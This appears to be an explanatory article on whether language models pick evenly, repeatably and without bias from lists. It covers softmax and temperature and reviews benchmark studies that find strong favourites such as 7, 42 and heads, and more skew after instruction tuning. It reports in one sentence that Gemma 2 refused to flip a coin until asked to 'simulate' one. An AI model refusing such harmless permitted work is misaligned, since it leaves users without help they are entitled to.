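# Using a language model to pick from a list: are its choices even, repeatable and unbiased?

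## What happens when a language model chooses from a list?

A language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and predicts what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. Chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to choose from lists. A teacher might paste in the names of a class and ask for one to go first, or an editor might send three headlines and ask for the best. Software can also use a model to choose without human supervision. For example, a program that handles customer messages might use a model to decide whether to look up an order or pass the case to a member of staff.

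These requests differ a good deal in what the person wants from them. The machinery that answers them is the same each time.

### From scores to a pick

Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service program has four possible next steps. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request.

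Logits are not probabilities (one of these is negative, and they do not add up to 1). A formula known as softmax converts them:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the conversion. In the toy case it has this effect:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
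|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The model's part ends with a row of probabilities like these. A separate and much simpler piece of software, the decoder, then makes the selection. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator, and selects the token whose stretch of the line contains that number. At temperature 1, looking up the order occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.637 and escalating occupies the stretch from 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 escalates the case. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes this sampling step as "external to the model". The model itself draws no random numbers, so it computes the same logits each time it is given the same text, weights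 and numerical conditions.

In greedy decoding, the decoder takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. This is roughly what a temperature setting of 0 means in practice, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. The decoder can also trim the list before drawing. In top-p sampling, it keeps the most probable tokens until their shares add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. With p at 0.95 and temperature 1, the toy program would never deny a request, because the first three steps already cover 0.981 and the fourth is discarded.

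Two options are equally likely only if their logits are equal, because the ratio between their probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T). Raising the temperature moves this ratio closer to 1 but never makes unequal options equally likely, and it also makes irrelevant tokens more likely. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that the top two logits of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were more than 14 apart on some tasks. Turning a gap of 14 into even a 70:30 split would take a temperature of 14 / ln(7/3), or nearly 17, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

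Many newer models do not let the caller set the temperature. According to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or top-p. The documentation of LiteLLM, a similar piece of software, states that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any value but the default. The thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum reproduces an error message according to which only a temperature of 1 is allowed. Even when the caller cannot change the setting, the decoder may still pick tokens at random.

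An option can also be longer than one token. If the answer is a single letter, such as "C", it may be one token, and the logit for C then bears directly on the choice. But "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, as Gu and colleagues point out, so the model chooses between them at the next token. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Some programs therefore restrict the decoder to permitted answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists this as a standard method, called grammar-constrained decoding. It guarantees a valid answer but does not make the valid answers more equally likely.

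A model's logits depend on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model with further training to follow instructions and hold conversations, and nearly every model the public uses is instruction-tuned. The further training changes the weights, so a base model and its instruction-tuned version can produce quite different logits for the same list.

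### When the model reasons first or calls a tool

Many recent models write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning is more text from the same process: the model scores tokens, the decoder draws one, and the drawn token becomes part of what the model reads next. By the time the answer is due, an earlier sentence may already have settled on the third option, and the final draw does little more than copy it out. The randomness has moved upstream into hundreds of small draws about wording, and nobody designed those to give four options a quarter each. Written out, the chance of option i is a sum over every reasoning trace r that the decoder might produce:

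P(i) = Σ_r P(r) × P(i | r)

In every trace, the last factor can be close to 1 for one option, whether the total is spread widely across the options or hardly at all.

When a model answers at once in a single token, a researcher can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D from one call. If the model reasons first, the probabilities apply only to that one reasoning trace. Gu and colleagues therefore switched reasoning off when they wanted to read logits, and counted finished answers in their main experiments. Outside researchers often can't get log-probabilities from reasoning models. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an OpenAI error message to that effect, although one contributor still got some from GPT-5.1. Without log-probabilities, researchers have to ask many times and count the answers, making each request an independent call in a fresh conversation with no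 earlier picks in view.

A tool changes the choice more than reasoning does. If the model can run code, it can write a line asking for a random whole number from 1 to 4. Another program executes the line and returns the result as text. The chance then comes from external randomness, a random value produced outside the model, and the model only has to match the number to an option. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. It multiplied the number by seven, dropped the fraction to get 4, and counted along the list from zero to purple. This is arithmetic with a right answer, which is very different from producing a random number. The choice is only as random as the number the model receives, and a program that starts its generator from the same value on each run will return the same number every time. If a model has a code tool but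 answers without calling it, the choice again depends on the model's own logits.

### Three kinds of pick

Whether a pick is good depends on what the user wanted. In a *random pick*, every listed option should have a stated chance, usually an equal one, as when drawing a raffle winner from four ticket holders. The chances may also be unequal, since a researcher who uses a model to stand in for survey respondents might want "yes" from 70 calls in 100 and "no" from the other 30.

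An *arbitrary pick* is one where any option will do and nobody has specified how likely each option should be. For example, two friends might ask a model to choose between four cafés that are equally close and equally good. If the model names the same café every time, neither friend loses anything.

In a *judged pick* the asker wants the best option, such as the strongest of three cover letters, so the choice should depend on how the options differ. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats softmax as what economists call a random utility model. Each option has a fixed worth, given by its logit, plus a random disturbance whose size depends on the temperature, and the option with the highest total wins. The correspondence is exact, but it holds for any logits, including the ones behind "heads" and "tails", so it cannot establish that a high logit reflects a judgement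 of merit.

A request such as "Pick one of these" often doesn't specify which of the three kinds of choice the user wants, and the answer can depend on how many times the question is asked. For one traveller, a choice among equally good itineraries is arbitrary. But if a travel site sends the same question to a model a million times, how often the model picks each hotel determines which hotels get guests, and the site may find that it wanted random picks.

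### Even, repeatable and unbiased

People tend to confuse three important properties of a language model's picks. The picks are *even* if each option gets its intended chance, *repeatable* if the same request gives the same pick, and *unbiased* if irrelevant features, such as an option's place in the list or its letter label, do not affect the pick.

A model that answers C to every question is perfectly repeatable but useless for drawing lots. It also fails as a judge, because it would choose whichever cover letter was labelled C. A model that always names the same café, whatever its position or label, is repeatable and unbiased but quite uneven. That is fine for the two friends but bad for the other three cafés.

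Evenness can also coexist with a severe bias. Suppose a model always takes the first item, and a program shuffles the list before each call. Over many calls every item wins equally often, though position alone decides each single pick. (Counterbalancing, which shows the options in different orders equally often, is how researchers separate the effect of place from that of content.)

Evenness and repeatability conflict. If two independent calls each pick the options with probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, the chance that they agree is the sum of the squared probabilities. For an even choice among four options, that chance is 0.25, so the calls disagree 75% of the time. A raffle requires this disagreement, but it would alarm anyone using the same model to grade cover letters.

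The harm from uneven choices depends on who is watching. Gu and colleagues describe a security program that must inspect one of four servers on each request while an attacker studies its habits. The attacker does best to attack the server that the program inspects least, and succeeds with probability 1 minus that server's share of inspections. If the program inspects each server with equal probability, the attacker succeeds 75 per cent of the time, the lowest rate possible. If it always inspects server C, the attacker can succeed every time by choosing another server. Language models' actual picks are also uneven, often heavily.

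### Measuring an uneven pick

Suppose a model chooses among four options 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the time, where an even split would be 25 per cent each. (For the attacker in the server example, that is a 90 per cent success rate.) Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The differences here are 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to 0.90, so the distance is 0.45. This means that 45 of every 100 picks would have to move to another option to make the split even.

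The measure works for any target. Jang and colleagues use it for unequal targets, and count a distance above 0.20 as a failure in their comparisons between models. A model that should answer A 70 per cent of the time but always answers A has a distance of 0.30. The measure can also compare two sets of results, as a test for bias requires. If the first option gets the 70 per cent, and the option that was last gets it after the researcher reverses the list, the two distributions over the options are 0.60 apart.

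Normalised entropy measures spread, from 0 when the same option always comes up to 1 when all K options come up equally often. The formula is −Σ p_i ln p_i, divided by ln K. In the example, the sum is 0.940 and ln 4 is 1.386, so the normalised entropy is 0.68. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this measure the Randomness Index in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They also report a simpler figure, the top option's share minus 1/K.

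| Shares of A, B, C, D (%) | Total variation distance from even | Normalised entropy | Top share minus 1/K | Chance that two calls agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 100, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The measures do not always rank models the same way. By top share, 50-50-0-0 looks less skewed than 70-10-10-10, although two of its options are never picked. The entropy of 70-10-10-10 is 0.68, which sounds more even than a split where one option gets seven picks in ten. No column shows which option a model favours, so two models with different favourites can have identical scores.

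All these figures come from a limited number of calls, so they vary by chance. If an option's true share is p, the observed share over n independent calls falls within about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) of it 95 times in 100. For an even two-way choice and 100 calls, the margin is about 10 points either way, so 58 heads in 100 is consistent with a fair coin. The margin is about 14 points for the 50 calls per question that Zheng and colleagues make, 7 for the 200 that Jang and colleagues usually make, and 3 for the 1,024 in the server test of Gu and colleagues. Halving the margin takes four times as many calls. Even a model that answers C in 50 calls out of 50 could still have a chance of close to 6 per cent of choosing another option on each call.

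A perfectly fair draw from a long list looks uneven when there are few calls per option. Two hundred fair draws of a number from 1 to 100 would typically be about 0.27 from even in total variation distance, and so would fail a threshold of 0.20. Small samples also lower measured entropy. Fifty calls can produce at most 50 different four-digit PINs out of 10,000, which caps normalised entropy at ln 50 / ln 10,000, or 0.42. Zheng and colleagues nonetheless report values up to 0.99 for random PINs, so they must have scaled that item differently, and its scores can't be compared directly with those for a coin toss.

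## Does a model told to pick at random pick evenly?

Language models told to pick at random rarely pick evenly, and some hardly vary their answers at all. Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave the four-server problem to three of Google's Gemini models. They told each model to act as a security patrol agent and inspect exactly one of servers A, B, C and D. They also told it to make each server equally likely, so that an attacker who adapts to the agent's habits can't exploit them. They sent this prompt to each model in 1,024 independent calls.

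Gu and colleagues calculated how often a hypothetical attacker would succeed by always targeting the server the model inspected least. If the model had split its inspections evenly, the attacker would have succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Against Gemini 3 Flash the figure was 96.6 per cent, because the model inspected the server it picked least in only about 35 of the 1,024 calls. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash it was 99.9 per cent, which means that each model inspected one of the servers only about once.

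This score is harsh because it depends only on the server the model inspects least. If a model split its inspections equally among three servers and never checked the fourth, the attacker would succeed 100 per cent of the time, even though the model's total variation distance from an even split would be a moderate 0.25. It is still the right score for a guard, because an attacker needs only one unguarded server. According to Gu and colleagues, strong models could identify uniform random inspection as the best strategy but didn't carry it out.

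The same researchers also asked for random digits from 0 to 9 and ran goodness-of-fit tests on the answers. The p-value from such a test is how often a fair process would produce counts at least as lopsided as the ones observed, and a value below 0.05 commonly counts as evidence against fairness. The p-value was 1.37 × 10⁻²³⁵ for Qwen3-32B and below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for Qwen3-8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. All four models also failed when asked for a decimal between 0 and 1 or a draw from a bell curve, where the highest p-value was 1.81 × 10⁻⁴².

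With enough calls, a test will give a tiny p-value even for a trivial lean, so the p-value alone doesn't show how large the lean is. But the chi-square test used for the digits also lets us calculate how often two calls would agree. Its statistic equals N × (K × Σp² − 1), where N is the number of calls, K is the number of options and Σp² is the chance that two calls agree. With 1,024 calls and ten digits, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ requires a statistic of about 1,420, which puts the chance of agreement at about 0.24. This is a large lean, since evenly chosen digits would agree 0.10 of the time, and a model would reach 0.24 if it gave one digit in 45 per cent of calls and spread the rest evenly over the other nine.

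### Two hundred items and seven models

Zheng and colleagues tested a wider range of choices with fewer calls for each. Their RandomBench benchmark has 200 items, half in text and half based on an image. In nearly all of them, the model is told to choose at random among options that the researchers treat as equivalent. They drew 50 picks per item from seven models at temperature 1, in English and in Chinese. Scores are normalised entropies, from 0 for the same answer every time to 1 for an even spread.

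| Model | Text, English | Text, Chinese | Images, English | Images, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

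Small samples lower these scores only slightly when there are few options. Fifty flips of a fair coin score 0.99 on average, and fifty fair picks from four options score 0.98. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to having one fixed answer per item. On the English text items, its most common answer exceeded an even share by an average of 57 percentage points, compared with 23 for Grok 4 Fast.

The language of the prompt matters more than I think most people would guess.

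Kimi K2.5 picks as evenly as any model in the table when the items are in English, but it is among the most rigid when the same items are in Chinese. A test in one language is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave in another.

Zheng and colleagues disabled explicit reasoning and told the models to output only the final answer, so the table doesn't describe a model that reasons first. Some items involve brands, textures or lifestyles, where the options may not be equivalent in the way that two sides of a coin are, so a low score could reflect the model's preferences as well as a poor draw. A few items hardly call for a random pick. One shows a line drawing of a cat with "DOG" written across it and has the instruction to name the animal in view. Six of the seven models answered "dog" all 50 times and scored zero on it, although giving the same answer every time to that question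 isn't a failure to pick at random.

On the item that asks for a random four-digit PIN, most of the models score above 0.87, although the published formula allows at most 0.42. If the calculation instead divided by the entropy of 50 equally likely options, a score near 1 would mean only that nearly all the PINs were different, and even 50 different PINs could all begin with 7. This doubt doesn't affect the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the model kept repeating the same PIN.

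### Coins and favourite numbers

A coin toss avoids most of these difficulties because heads and tails are equivalent. Zheng and colleagues gave their coin-toss prompt to seven models in four languages, making 28 combinations. Only seven combinations had a split of 64:36 or closer, which is about the most uneven result that 50 flips of a fair coin would plausibly produce. GPT 5.1 gave heads 84 per cent of the time in English and 54 per cent in Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split exactly 50:50 in Spanish but gave the same side in all 50 calls in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one side at least 90 per cent of the time in every language, but that side was tails in English, Chinese and Spanish and heads in French.

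Older models leaned more consistently towards heads. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked six models from 2023 and 2024 to flip a fair coin. At temperature 1, GPT-4 gave heads 89 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 90 per cent, while Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 never gave tails. Gemma 2 refused to flip a coin until asked to "simulate" one. People also favour heads, but less strongly; about 80 per cent start with heads when they make up a series of coin flips. In the English version of the RandomBench item, however, the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus all lean towards tails, so their picks don't simply copy the human habit.

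Models resemble people more closely when they pick numbers. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for a random number between 1 and 5, 1 and 10, or 1 and 100. The test covered seven languages and six temperatures, with 100 independent calls for each combination, or 75,600 in all. Between 1 and 5, the models usually picked 3 and almost never picked 1 or 5. Between 1 and 10, they favoured 7, which made up roughly 80 per cent of the answers from GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0. Between 1 and 100, popular answers included 37, 42, 47 and 73, and four of the six models stayed roughly between 20 and 90.

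People asked for a number from 1 to 5 also tend to say 3 or 4. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal poll of about 9,000 American students in which 7 was the favourite number from 1 to 10. In a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people, numbers containing a 7, such as 37, 73 and 77, were popular in the range up to 100, and multiples of ten were unpopular. These surveys asked many people once each, whereas the experiments asked one model many times. Even when 7 is the favourite, plenty of people say other numbers, such as 4 or 9, but a program that calls a single model gets the same favourite again and again.

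Gu and colleagues also found a preference for 7 and 42 in newer models than those Coronado-Blázquez tested. When Zheng and colleagues asked models for a whole number from −10 to 10, the most common favourites were 3, 7, −3 and −7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same number in all 50 calls, in both English and Chinese.

### Many picks in one conversation

A model behaves quite differently when it can see its earlier picks. Gu and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a digit, each time listing every digit it had already given. The totals were fairly close to even, but the model tended to avoid digits it had recently given. When the prompt mentioned only the most recent digit, the totals were badly uneven, and the answers tended to alternate between 7 and either 1 or 2.

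Asking for a long list in a single response has a similar effect. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) compared this with independent calls on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 15 distributions, such as an even spread between 0 and 1 and a coin weighted 70/30. For each distribution, each model produced 1,000 values in one response and 1,000 more in independent calls. A set of values passed if a test against the requested distribution gave a p-value above 0.01. In independent calls, ten of the 11 models passed on none of the distributions, and the other passed only on the weighted coin. In single responses, the best model passed on 40 per cent of the distributions and the median model on 7 per cent.

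The weighted coin suggests how the independent calls went wrong. Five of the 11 models ended up 0.32 away from the target, which, give or take some noise in the comparison sample, is what a model would score if it always answered 1 instead of usually answering 1. When a model gives all its answers in a single response, its earlier answers are in its context, so it can add a 0 after a long row of 1s.

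More even totals don't make the individual picks unpredictable. A model that listed the digits 0 to 9 in order, over and over, would have perfectly even totals, and Gu and colleagues found responses close to this, in which the values repeated every ten places. They also found that the first values of separate responses were unevenly distributed, so a program that asks for a long list and uses only the first entry gains little.

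Psychologists have studied the same weakness in people for more than a century. A fair coin switches between heads and tails on half of all flips. People who make up a sequence switch about 60 per cent of the time and avoid long runs, because a run of five heads doesn't look random to them. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked models for 20 flips at a time and cut the answers into overlapping stretches of eight, each with seven chances to switch. Fair flips would switch 3.5 times per stretch on average. Most of the models switched about five times, or 71 per cent of the time, even at higher temperatures, and they produced fewer long runs than people do. At temperature 0, GPT-4 often alternated from start to finish.

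The researchers measured how predictable this made the flips by fitting a regression that guessed the eighth flip from the previous seven. For a fair coin, the best guess is always 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. The best predictions of human sequences have an error slightly above 0.24, so people are only slightly more predictable than a coin. Most of the models were more predictable than people. The error was 0.149 for a small version of Llama 3 but 0.248 for its successor, Llama 3.1, which is nearly as good as a coin. The two models share a tokenizer, so the difference must come from something in their training.

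The habit also appears outside coin flips. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked Llama 3.1 to assign 20 patients at random to treatment or control, it switched groups from one patient to the next 80 per cent of the time. In a real trial, a doctor who knew the last patient's group could then guess the next patient's correctly four times in five, which randomisation is meant to prevent.

### When the pick is part of a longer task

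People ask a model for a random number less often than they give it a task that includes a random pick, such as deciding which option in a quiz should be correct. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question and give the correct answer, without mentioning chance, and the correct answer was very often C.

Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical questions each, in independent calls, and explicitly told them to place the correct answer randomly and evenly among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 54.6 per cent of questions and at A in 4.5 per cent, so a student who always answered C would get more than half of its questions right. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8 per cent and at D in 5.5 per cent. The instruction clearly didn't produce an even spread, but we can't tell how much it helped, because the experiments with and without it used different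 models and subjects.

In another task from the same paper, the models wrote descriptions of a person in a coat, to serve as prompts for an image generator. They were told to choose the coat's colour from seven options with equal probability, but Llama 3.3 chose green 96 per cent of the time. The instructions also set shares for gender and ethnicity based on the American census. GPT-4o described a man in 75 per cent of cases, when the target was 49.5 per cent, and never described a Hispanic person, when the target was 20 per cent. A set of training images made from these descriptions would have the same skew, which nobody could detect from a single description.

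### Arbitrary picks

An uneven result breaks no instruction when any option will do, but it can matter to someone who assumes that the model's choice is as good as a coin toss. In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, Alonso (2026) tested whether models choose evenly between two ordinary words, such as "sweet" and "bitter", when neither is meant to be correct. He used 30 pairs and collected 48,316 usable answers from 42 models. Each pair appeared in both orders, sometimes alone and sometimes after a sentence that gave a weak hint of context.

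Without the added sentence, the models chose the first word 67.5 per cent of the time, averaged over the two orders. They also favoured particular words, choosing "sweet" over "bitter" in 90.6 per cent of answers, "smooth" over "rough" in 88.3 per cent and "up" over "down" in 82.5 per cent. Position can't explain these figures, because each pair was counterbalanced across the two orders. Word frequency doesn't fully explain the preferences either. The models favoured the more common word in only 19 of the 30 pairs, and they chose "mellow" over the far more common "sharp" 70 per cent of the time.

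The study has not been peer reviewed. Alonso published it himself on Crow Tech's website and used AI tools to help run it and write it up. He set the temperature at 0.7, which exaggerates any preference. For a one-token answer, a 60:40 preference at temperature 1 becomes roughly 64:36. He also tested each model on each pair only ten times per condition, so a result for one model on one pair is very rough. The service that relayed the calls used several hosts for some open-weight models (those that anyone can download and host), and first-word rates for the same model differed by up to 8 percentage points between hosts. None of this could plausibly produce a 90:10 split over some 800 answers from dozens of models, so the overall finding looks sound even if the rankings of individual models are unreliable.

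Alonso is careful to describe these results as regularities in behaviour and not as evidence of beliefs or any other inner state.

### Reasoning and newer models

The evidence so far suggests that reasoning before answering doesn't lead a model to correct its uneven choices. In their main experiments, Gu and colleagues mostly used models that reason by default, and those models failed the tests on digits. Switching reasoning off didn't help, and it made Qwen3-8B worse. The model then gave 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

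One summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning includes the correct one-in-ten chance for each of ten digits and a claim that an internal random number generator had produced a 3, but the final answer was 8. Coronado-Blázquez found a similar mismatch in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which often printed a different number from the one its reasoning had settled on. The model could reason for several minutes over a single number, proposing to roll imaginary dice, add up the letters of a word or run Python code that it had no means of running. In about 60 per cent of calls, it eventually fell back on something like instinct. Its picks were hardly more even than those of Mistral and Llama 3.1, which don't reason at length.

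*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 448 problems that each ask for one random outcome. The researchers made 100 independent calls per problem and passed a model on that problem if a statistical test couldn't tell its answers from genuine draws. The test was lenient, since a model failed only if the p-value was below 0.0001. On the written and code problems, turning reasoning on raised the pass rates of four open-weight models by 0 to 3.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2 gained the most and still passed only 23 per cent.

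With reasoning off, newer and more expensive models had no clear advantage. GPT-5.4 passed 15 per cent of all the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 just under 5 per cent, while the older GPT-4o passed 24 per cent. About 20 of the problems asked for a random shuffle of a short list but were scored only on which item came first, so they amount to random picks from a list. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed all of them, and missed by a wide margin, since with 100 calls the cut-off allows the cumulative shares to be out by about 22 percentage points. For example, a model that never moved the third of three items to the front would be at least 33 points out.

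Zheng and colleagues also argue that stronger models are worse at this, because models ranked higher on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, had lower entropy in their tests. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone could account for much of the pattern. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro left one of its four servers almost unguarded, and Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning Gu and colleagues say can't be switched off, passed the test for at most one of 15 distributions in Zhao and colleagues' independent calls. These results may not apply to the newer models released since.

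Reasoning sometimes widens the set of options a model considers. Abaskohi and colleagues tested the numbers that appeared in Qwen3.5-35B's reasoning in place of its final answers. In samples of 20, the numbers from the reasoning passed on 47 per cent of problems and the final answers on 17 per cent. The reasoning contained a fair variety of candidates, but the model repeatedly gave the same one as its final answer.

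## Why are the picks uneven?

The picks are uneven because the probabilities the model gives the decoder are already lopsided. The decoder draws fairly from them. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin that lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time and asked a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for one flip. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8 per cent before the decoder drew an answer.

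Jang and colleagues give the fullest account of how this happens. They mainly tested GPT-4o, calling it 200 times per test at temperature 1. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When the range was 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97 per cent of calls. It called heads in 85 per cent of coin flips, and the letter it chose most often was G, at 47 per cent. Its decimals between 0 and 1 clustered around 0.55 and all fell between 0.27 and 0.76.

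The researchers then forbade each favourite by name. No reply broke the ban, but a new favourite appeared. Without 42, the model gave 37 in 52 per cent of calls, and without 7 it gave 3 in 71 per cent. This is roughly what softmax predicts if a ban removes one option and leaves the other logits unchanged, because the remaining options then share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities. On that assumption, 37 needed only about 12 per cent of the original calls to reach 52 per cent after 42 was banned. The choices were more evenly spread among the letters, and without G the new favourite, K, reached only 16 per cent.

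Five other models also had favourites between 1 and 100, though some were much stronger than others:

| Model | Favourite | Share of calls (%) | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33 | 18 |

Two hundred fair draws would produce about 87 different numbers, so GPT-5.4 is much closer to fair than the rest, but still some way off.

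### A 70:30 split that comes out 100:0

Jang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B in all 200. In another test, they asked it to answer 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4. It avoided 2, 3 and 4 as asked, but it also never gave 5.

In the 70:30 test, the logit for A was 14.75 higher than the logit for B. At temperature 1, B's chance of being picked is therefore exp(−14.75), or about 4 in 10 million. Temperature 2 halves the gap to 7.375 and raises B's chance to about 6 in 10,000. The requested split would need a temperature of about 17.4, far above OpenAI's limit of 2.

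A temperature of 17.4 would be unusable because it would make the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary much more even, not just those of A and B. A token with a logit 30 below A's would be 18 per cent as likely as A, and with many thousands of such tokens, the reply would almost always be junk. When Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as far as 10, many replies already lacked a usable answer, and the picks still failed the fairness tests.

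Stating the split in the prompt widened the gap between the logits. A led B by 6.5 when the prompt gave no shares, and by 14.75 when it asked for a 70:30 split. In a test with five options, the top two logits were level when the prompt gave no shares, and more than 16 apart when it gave shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent.

The instruction seems to have worked as a hint about the right answer. Someone guessing a single flip of a 70:30 coin should always guess the more likely side, and a model that has learned to give the best answer may do the same when the user wants a random draw. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which the prompt described someone reaching blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7 per cent instead of the correct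 50.3 per cent.

### What training changes

Training a base model further to follow instructions makes this problem worse. Jang and colleagues tested three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on five targets: a fair coin, a 70:30 split, an even split among five options and two uneven splits among five. The figures below are average total variation distances from the target.

| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
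|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models aren't good samplers either. All three missed both uneven five-way splits by 0.30 or more. The further training reduced the Llama model's error on the 70:30 split from 0.15 to 0.02, but the average error rose in all three families. A second run with a different random seed gave the same ordering.

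The comparison is imperfect because the researchers showed the base models three worked examples, since these models don't reliably follow bare instructions, but showed the instruction-tuned models none. A further experiment used the same prompt throughout. The researchers calculated how tuning had changed a model's weights, then added 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 per cent of that change to the base model's weights. For Qwen2.5, the error rose at every step, from 0.198 to 0.248, 0.291, 0.379, 0.459 and 0.519. For OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it stayed flat between 0 and 25 per cent and then climbed from 0.234 to 0.410. I find this the most convincing evidence in the paper, because only the weights change.

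A control suggests that not all further training has this effect. Alibaba built Qwen2.5-Coder by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens that weren't instructions. Its error was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 in that comparison, while the instruction-tuned version's error was 0.540.

OLMo-2 also shows where the damage builds up, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training:

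- The base model had an error of 0.236.
- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, raised it to 0.321.
- Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, raised it to 0.411.
- Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check raised it to 0.442.

Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show what any stage would do alone. The effect doesn't require reinforcement learning from human feedback, since Mistral's public description of its model mentions only supervised fine-tuning. The training data may matter as much as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the later Olmo 3 through their training and found that the same method left different amounts of variety depending on the data. The study measured the variety of outputs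 on 15 tasks and didn't focus on random picks, so it is only indirect evidence here.

Gu and colleagues found the same contrast between base and tuned models with a different method. They switched off reasoning, asked for a digit from 0 to 9 and read the probabilities of the first token. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, put 69 per cent on 3, 15 per cent on 7 and 0.02 per cent on 1. Its base model's probabilities ranged only from 5.7 per cent for 9 to 13.6 per cent for 4. By my calculation, the reasoning model was 0.65 from an even split and the base model 0.11. The reasoning model normally writes at length before it answers, so this test doesn't quite show how it behaves in use.

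West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four instruction-tuned versions of it, at two sizes. They asked each for a whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' most common answer was 7, by a modest margin, while Meta's own tuned version gave 7 most of the time. The larger models chose less evenly than the smaller ones.

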